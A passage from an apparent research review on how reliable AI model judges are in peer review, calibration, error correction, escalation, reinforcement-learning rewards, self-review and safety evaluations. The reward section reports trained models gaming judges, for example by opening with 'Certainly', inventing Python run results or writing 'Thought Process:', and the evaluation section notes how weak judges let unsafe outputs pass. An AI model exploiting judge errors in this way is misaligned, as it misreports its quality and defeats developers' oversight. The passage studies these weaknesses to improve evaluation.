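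Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also had nine AI systems make the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading AI reviews, but most rejected it after reading the human reviews.

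Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None both made the judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

Other tasks show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models on whether one sentence follows from another, using items labelled by 100 people each. The nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

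Better models may make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the strongest models can therefore be a poor choice. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel improved when weaker models, ranked 15th to 32nd for accuracy, replaced some of the top six, whose judgments had mostly duplicated one another.

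### Finding faults and giving a verdict

Shared errors do less damage when the aim is to list faults, because a fault that only one reviewer notices still makes the list but would barely change an average score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate on such a list, as they did with MagicSchool's 21 judges.

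All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. If human reviewers often criticise papers for leaving things out, the same difficulty in noticing omissions could explain some of the weaknesses that the panel of eight missed. In tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models were also poor at recognising when their own explanations were incomplete.

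Overall verdicts are less dependable. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature* and *Cell* had published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, but the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. When the articles contained a planted flaw, the models found it between 17.0% and 60.5% of the time. A reviewer that objects to every article doesn't help an editor choose among them, though some of the demands for revision may have been fair, since published articles have faults too.

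Finer distinctions are even harder for models to make. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models scored 300 conference papers and used a narrower range of scores than people did. None of them reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks.

Some evidence points the other way. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The biologist Heng Li objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that ChatGPT did some of the judging, and that the journal editors who did the rest had not read the papers closely. Li also cites a survey at a large AI conference, where authors preferred AI reviews in more categories than they preferred human ones,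 but listed weak big-picture judgement among the AI reviews' main faults.

These findings are compatible, because a model can write a clear, detailed review that reaches a poor overall judgment. That would be a kind of reverse gap, but none of these studies measured both the writing and the judgment against a known answer. Wei and colleagues compared the models with recorded human opinions, and their main count of missed weaknesses gave no credit for problems that only the models noticed. Human decisions are also an unreliable standard, as the modest agreement between the two NeurIPS committees showed.

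### A score may matter more than the role

The August studies are not a matched comparison, because Chen and colleagues did not ask their agents to choose between proposals, and Baig and colleagues did not have their judges run experiments. The more important difference may be that the agents could see from a score when an idea had failed, while the judges in *TASTE* had to choose without that feedback. An agent with poor judgment can still succeed when it has such a score, because a bad guess uses up only one test.

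If having a score is what matters, models should also struggle to *do* research without one. The evidence on this is slight. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two AI-written proposals from 40 candidates and entered them in a real selection round for an Anthropic research programme, without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to having been tested in both roles. Researchers gave its proposals for *TASTE* a 3 or higher in about half of their ratings, where a 3 meant an idea a junior researcher might pitch. When it judged those proposals, it scored 45%, which is no better than guessing. This looks like a reverse gap, but the two figures are on different scales. The proposals had also been through several rounds of selection, some of which used human-written proposals as a guide.

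Judges often do better when they have something to check against, such as tests for a program or a reference solution for a proof. A fairer trial for research would have agents rank their ideas before testing them, then compare the ranking with the results instead of with expert opinion. It would also show how much of the agents' success came from choosing well and how much from trying many things.

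Much safety research has no metric to improve, because it concerns how future systems might behave. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating such work could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They expect the AI agents doing the research to make the same mistakes, because the agents would share weights, training and data. Several studies might then contain the same mistake and seem to confirm one another, and someone who treated their findings as independent would trust the combined result too much.

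## How far a judge's confidence can be trusted

If a judge were less confident when it was wrong, people could check only its low-confidence verdicts. How well this works depends on the judge's calibration and on whether its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts and states how sure it is of each.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
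|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of verdicts in each row:

ECE = 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.105

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. At 95% confidence, a right verdict adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.205.

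A developer could replace the judge's 80% confidence with 70% and its 95% with 80%. The ECE would fall to zero, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.191. Another judge that was also right 73 times out of 100, but gave a confidence of 73% every time, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.197. A judge can therefore have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

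The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on answering questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

### What adjustment can fix

A judge's overconfidence is easy to correct with some labelled examples, as in the table. The correction changes only the confidence scores, not the verdicts.

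A badly placed threshold is easy to correct. Suppose a judge scores good outputs between 60 and 90 and bad ones between 20 and 50, but accepts only those above 85. It will reject most of the good outputs. Lowering the threshold to 55 will make it accept all of them while still rejecting every bad one.

Changing the threshold or rescaling the scores doesn't help a judge that can't tell good outputs from bad ones. If both kinds get the same spread of scores, every threshold accepts the same share of each, so balanced accuracy is always 50%. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones either. On an even mix of the two, a perfectly calibrated version of this judge would give every output a 50% chance of being good.

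*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models pick the better of two responses. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, was right only 47% of the time on difficult chat comparisons and 48% on safety, even when it could reason first. Guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-4B reached 79% and 88% with reasoning. Written criteria raised the 4B model's safety score from 84% to 95% without reasoning, but lowered the 0.6B model's from 48% to 44%, so a developer with such a weak judge needs a different one.

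A judge's confidence can also fail to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate confidence from judges' hidden states. On JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark, the probe for Llama 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.077, compared with 0.145 for the confidence the model stated. The AUROC was 58% for both. The probe's confidence matched the judge's accuracy more closely on average, but it was no better at showing which verdicts to check.

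### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated runs

Developers can measure a judge's confidence by asking how sure it is, reading the probability it assigns to its verdict token, or running it several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

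In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models judge whether 2,700 pieces of text were faithful to their sources and state how confident they were. Hsiao then warned the models that they had been consistently overconfident in the past, and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. The table shows results for seven of the ten.

| Judge | Calibration error, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
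|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.112 → 0.044 | 81.7% → 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.177 → 0.135 | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.097 → 0.076 | 82.4% → 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.127 → 0.091 | 81.3% → 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.091 → 0.033 | 80.9% → 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.102 → 0.081 | 81.5% → 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 → 0.112 | 83.3% → 83.0% |

All ten judges became better calibrated and less overconfident, mostly because of the warning, but their balanced accuracy changed little. It fell by one to three points for the older models.

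To check whether the judges' thresholds were badly placed, Hsiao also compared their verdicts with the best that any cutoff on their stated confidence could produce. With the new instructions, the difference was close to zero for models released since mid-2025. Moving the threshold would therefore have barely helped on this task. Nearly a fifth of verdicts were still wrong, and those errors need some other remedy.

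Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. Where they are available, they can recover information that a single score loses. A judge may give two responses 4 out of 5 even though it nearly gave one of them a 5. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its own pairwise comparisons 23.3% of the time. They cut this to 14.9% by using a finer scale, averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and handling ties in the comparisons better.

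However, token probabilities are not necessarily better calibrated than stated confidence. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), GPT-4o judged claims from three datasets. On one of them, SciFact, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 for both stated confidence and token probabilities. A measure of whether its judgments stayed consistent under different assumptions had a lower ECE of 0.30, but was still poorly calibrated.

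Agreement across repeated runs can also mislead, because a judge often repeats its mistakes, as MagicSchool's judges did. Radharapu and colleagues compared agreement over ten runs with stated confidence and probes, using pairs of responses to questions with known answers. Developers had trained the J1 models specifically to judge.

| Judge | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement over ten runs | ECE, probe |
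|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| Llama Scout | 0.160 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.119 |

For six of the eight judges, running the judge ten times gave a worse estimate than asking it once. The probes did best for every judge except GPT-OSS, but they need labelled verdicts and access to hidden states.

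The probes' advantage disappeared on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. J1 Llama 8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 there, compared with 0.190 for its probe. On JudgeBench, the same judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263. Constant high confidence is well calibrated when a judge is nearly always right, so a good ECE on easy material is weak evidence of how well calibrated the judge will be on harder cases.

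Some leading models are more confident when they are wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence on their mistakes, so checking only their low-confidence verdicts would have been a poor way to find their errors. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and barely varied. The task is unusual, and these results may not hold on others.

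### Confidence when answering and when judging

A model could also show a reverse gap in confidence, by being better calibrated when it answers than when it judges. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is the closest test of this. Six open chat models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four options. The models then judged each option separately.

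| Model | ECE as answerer | ECE as judge, token probability | ECE as judge, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Five of the six models were worse calibrated as judges when confidence was measured by token probabilities, which is the fairer comparison, though Llama 70B was only barely worse. All six were much worse when confidence was measured by stated percentages.

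The comparison still favours the answering role. An answerer's four probabilities must add up to 100%, but a judge that sees one option at a time can be confident in several. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, its confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Three of every four options were also wrong, so a judge that was 100% sure every option was right would have an ECE of 0.75. Several of the ECEs for stated percentages are close to that. Rescaling each model's four judgments to add up to 100% would be a better test.

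Chat training may also affect calibration more than the judging role does. Before this training, three of the six models were worse calibrated as judges than as answerers, and three were better. Gemma 3 27B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 as an answerer and 0.04 as a judge.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message. On MMLU, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's reply, depending on how the researchers asked, and 8 to 22 points higher for GPT-5.2. Because the researchers tried all four options in turn, the models had not chosen most of these answers, so presenting an answer as the model's own was enough to raise its confidence.

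Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. But the extra confidence applied to right and wrong answers alike, so removing it may not make the wrong ones easier to find.

### Correcting the total for known errors

A judge with many errors can still give a good estimate of how many outputs are good, if people have measured its error rates. Let *p* be the true share of good outputs, *t* the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs, and *f* the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Then

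observed acceptance = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and rearranging gives

*p* = (observed acceptance − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

If *t* is 0.80, *f* is 0.10 and the judge accepts 66% of outputs, then

*p* = (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

The judge's raw acceptance rate understates quality by 14 points because the judge wrongly rejects a fifth of the good outputs. If fewer than a third of the outputs were good, it would overstate quality, because false acceptances would outnumber false rejections.

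Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges and worked out its margin of error in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They tested it by using GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points.

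Much of this uncertainty comes from estimating *t* and *f*. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad outputs to measure the judge in the example. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the 80% estimate a margin of about nine points either way, however many new outputs the judge reads. If people instead labelled 200 of the new outputs without using the judge, the margin would be under six points. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena was good enough to beat direct human labelling, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

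Reusing a small set of labels across many verdicts can make it worthwhile to correct for a judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognised that two comments made a similar point. The model judged 61 of the 70 similar pairs to be similar, along with 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The paper then used those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

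### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by *t* − *f*, which is Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error. In the table below, *t* is 0.80, 80% of the outputs are good, and the observed acceptance rate is three points too high by chance.

| *f* | *t* − *f* | True acceptance rate | Estimated share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 66% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 74% | 90% |
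| 0.70 | 0.10 | 78% | 110% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 80% | No estimate possible |

When *t* equals *f*, the judge accepts the same share of good and bad outputs, so its acceptance rate gives no information about quality. A similar problem arises when a judge finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which a production judge flagged nothing. Without human labels, that result could not put any limit on the true failure rate.

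The correction also assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of good outputs changes, provided the judge's error rates don't. But those rates can depend on which model wrote the outputs. Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but its style leads the judge to accept only 70% of its good outputs. The judge will accept 58% of its outputs overall, and correcting that figure with the old rates will give an estimate of 69%. The second model will appear 11 points worse than the first, although they are equally good.

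Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more severe case with Mistral Large as the judge. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
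| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error and indicated the wrong model as better, with high confidence. Measuring error rates separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It identified the better model but overstated its lead.

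Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, but it doesn't always reveal a problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Passing doubtful cases to someone else

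The correction estimates how many outputs are good but doesn't identify them. When a judge's confidence in an individual verdict is low, it can abstain and leave the case to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for choosing the confidence threshold so that the remaining verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

They start with a set of human-labelled cases and a very high confidence threshold, then lower the threshold step by step. At each step they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit on how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. They stop before that limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% certainty. If 100 cases are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on five, the upper limit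 is about 9% and the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the limit is just over 10% and the threshold fails, even though the judge agreed with people 94% of the time.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement. Mistral-7B judged first and passed doubtful cases to GPT-3.5, which passed its own doubtful cases to GPT-4. The system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with the theoretical guarantee. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it gave them a probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42% of trials.

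Better confidence estimates let the system keep more cases. Jung and colleagues gave the judge example preferences from five different annotators and averaged its verdicts across them. Compared with GPT-4's stated confidence, this method lowered ECE on the summaries from about 0.19 to 0.04 and raised AUROC from 55% to 76%.

There is a limit to what any confidence estimate can achieve. If a judge is wrong on a share *μ* of cases and the target error rate is *α*, it has to abstain on at least

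(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains. This minimum applies when every abstention removes a mistake. GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 21% of the summary pairs, so with perfect knowledge of its own mistakes it could have met the 90% target by abstaining on about 12%. Jung and colleagues' system abstained on 44%. Some of that came from the safety margin and the cheaper judges, but much of it probably reflects how imperfectly confidence identified the mistakes.

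The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In the 2026 study, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers of thresholds from one dataset to another. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a related guarantee, set while a model answers alone, can fail even if the questions don't change, because the model tends to go along with other agents' answers once it reads them.

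Even when the guarantee holds, it covers the average case, so a judge could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on one topic. It is also a guarantee of agreement with most annotators, who may be wrong.

Passing a case to a stronger model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites evidence that cheap decision models and model judges tend to err on the same items, much like the panels of reviewers in the previous section. People may err more independently, but they can review only a limited number of cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which offers a similar guarantee for comparing chatbot replies, leaves open how people should handle the cases on which the judges abstain. At the abstention rate in Jung and colleagues' summary test, people would have to review about 443,000 of every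 million pairs.

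## What the asymmetry means for oversight by model judges

People can't review hundreds of thousands of doubtful verdicts, so developers let model judges decide many cases alone. They use the verdicts to train models, check answers before users see them, score safety tests and raise alarms about deployed systems. A judge whose errors do little harm in one of these uses can be useless in another.

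### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a judge can supply the reward. Suppose it gives 1 to every output it accepts and 0 to every output it rejects. The expected reward is then the judge's acceptance rate. In the previous section's symbols, where *p* is the share of good outputs and the judge accepts good ones at rate *t* and bad ones at rate *f*,

expected reward = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*

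The judge from the first section has a *t* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.4. If a model raises its share of good outputs from 50% to 60%, its expected reward rises only from 0.60 to 0.64. With a perfect judge, it would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. The judge's errors scale the gain by *t* − *f*, which is Youden's J, so a judge with a low J rewards improvement only weakly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how random judging errors affect a common training method that compares several outputs for the same question. The effect depends on J, the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If J is positive, the share of bad outputs shrinks. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They confirmed this by training a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. In their theory,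 any positive J eventually leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only slows learning.

Real training runs stop long before reaching their eventual result, so noise still lowers performance. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Rad and colleagues' formula suggests why the kind of error a judge makes matters even when J is the same. In the formula, the training signal (the average advantage of a good output over a bad one) is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies the formula to two invented judges, each with a J of 0.3.

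| Judge | Signal when 20% of outputs are good | Signal when 80% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (*t* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Lenient (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The lenient judge gives a weaker signal than the strict one on tasks the model usually fails, because most of the outputs it rewards are bad. The strict judge gives the weaker signal when the model usually gets the task right, as it does in a reverse gap caused by false rejections. So the common advice to treat false acceptances as the worse error may not hold for a model that already does the task well, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

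Models can learn even when some of their rewards are wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed all the verdicts on a randomly chosen share of problems. With up to 20% of problems reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the score without reversals, although the margins of error allow a loss of more than four points. Reversing verdicts on individual outputs did more harm. Reversing 10% of them lowered the score at the model's best checkpoint by about four points, compared with about one point for reversing every verdict on 10% of problems.

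Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after clean training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Almost all the studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model, and one Qwen model improved by 21 points even with completely random rewards. The tolerance of noisy rewards may therefore be specific to Qwen models.

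### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random errors occur at the same rate whatever the model does. Systematic errors depend on something in the output, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can change how often they occur. This lets it raise its reward without raising *p*, either by giving good answers in a form the judge accepts, which increases *t*, or by giving bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts, which increases *f*. The first does little harm, but the second rewards the model for bad answers.

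Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, using an accurate checker to which they had added specific errors.

In the most extreme test of false rejections, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so the models got almost no reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. After a delay, both became better at arithmetic.

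False acceptances had worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under an accurate checker. The model had learned to write what looked like Python code and then make up the result of running it.

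The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, probably because the checker pushed the models towards consistently high or low answers.

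Model judges show the same problem even when nobody deliberately adds errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a model learned to give a judge little more than "Thought Process:", one of the phrases that earlier research had found judges accept.

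Wrong answer keys can be harmful too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier training data described as entirely wrong contained right answers. After they removed these, training on wrong labels left models 8–10% worse on mathematics than training on clean data. Real annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. These results are consistent with the experiments on random noise, because a model can learn a particular mistake when the answer key repeats it.

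A developer who knows *t* and *f* can adjust the training to account for them, much as the formula in the previous section corrects a total. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of error rates from a small labelled set and assume that the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. But a related correction failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

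Occasional access to an accurate checker is a more direct remedy. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker in every tenth training step, models that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing a collapse required using the checker in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever triggered the false acceptances, while also learning to do the arithmetic correctly.

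### Self-review before an answer goes out

Many systems ask a model to check its answer and revise it if the check fails. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 90% right. As a judge, it rejects 26% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. After a rejection, the revised answer is right 70% of the time if the original was right and 30% if it was wrong.

| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
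|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 2,340 | 950 |
| Right after revision | 1,638 | 285 |
| Change in right answers | −702 | +285 |

Revising every answer the judge rejects leaves the model with 8,583 right answers, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 85.8%. The judge is still good by most measures. It catches nearly every mistake, its balanced accuracy is 84.5%, and 99.3% of the answers it accepts are right. A developer would be pleased with it as a way to decide which answers to send without further checks.

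To find when review helps, let *c* be the share of wrong answers that end up right and *h* the share of right answers that end up wrong. If *p* is the model's accuracy before review, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *h*

and review improves accuracy only if

*c* / *h* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the example, *c* is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%, and *h* is 0.26 × 0.30, or 7.8%. Review would help a model with a starting accuracy below about 78.5% and hurt one above it. At a starting accuracy of 90%, review would help only if the judge rejected fewer than about 10.6% of right answers.

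*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and shows that it gets harder to meet as accuracy rises. At 75% accuracy, *c* has to be more than three times *h*. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times *h*, so if review spoils more than about 5% of the right answers, even fixing every wrong one won't make up for it.

Repeating the review doesn't solve this. If *c* and *h* stay the same, each round moves accuracy closer to *c* / (*c* + *h*), which is 78.5% in the example. A second round would lower the model's accuracy from 85.8% to 83.2%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also describes accuracy approaching a limit over repeated rounds. Accuracy could exceed that limit if an accurate outside check stopped the model from revising answers that were already right.

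Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested a single round of revision on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. A large overall gain could hide a high rate of right answers changed to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school mathematics despite losing 19% of its right answers, because it started at only about 17% accuracy and had few to lose.

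Revision also did less harm where answers were easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that revision improved results overall on every benchmark tested. It turned right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases on logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, compared with up to 13.25% on harder benchmarks. We would expect this difference if false rejections cause much of the damage, but the comparison includes only one easily checked benchmark.

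Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
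| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini caught the most mistakes, but its gain of six points could easily be due to chance. It also rejected 18 right answers, though when revising, it left 15 of them unchanged and made the other three wrong. If it had acted on all 18 criticisms and got each answer wrong, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%. Even with the rates it actually showed, the formula gives a loss of about three points for a model that starts at 90%.

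The study is small, and two details may have affected the comparison. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have rejected some solutions because earlier steps were cut off. In addition, 16% of gpt-oss's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which could have lowered its false-rejection rate. The difference in final accuracy between Gemini and gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

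Self-review can also fail by approving too much. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models checking their own answers to questions about medical images and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Such a reviewer would spoil few good answers but let most of the bad ones reach the user.

### Scores in safety evaluations

A false rejection in an evaluation makes good behaviour hard to demonstrate, though it does no direct harm to that behaviour because an evaluation doesn't change the model it tests. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 tests, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of safe responses. The report will list about 50 failures. Until someone reads the rejected responses, the developer can't distinguish this model from one that fails 5% of the time and is graded by a perfect judge.

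The same judge can also hide improvement. Suppose it catches half of all unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a developer halves a model's true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the share of flagged responses falls only from 5.9% to 5.45%. With 1,000 tests, that difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The developer might conclude that the safety work had failed and abandon it.

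False acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections here because they can get an unsafe model certified. If the judge misses a particular kind of harm, such as the earlier example of unsafe content behind an apology, running more tests will only make the wrong result look more certain. Correcting the total for the judge's measured error rates helps with both kinds of error, but only if those rates hold for the model under test.

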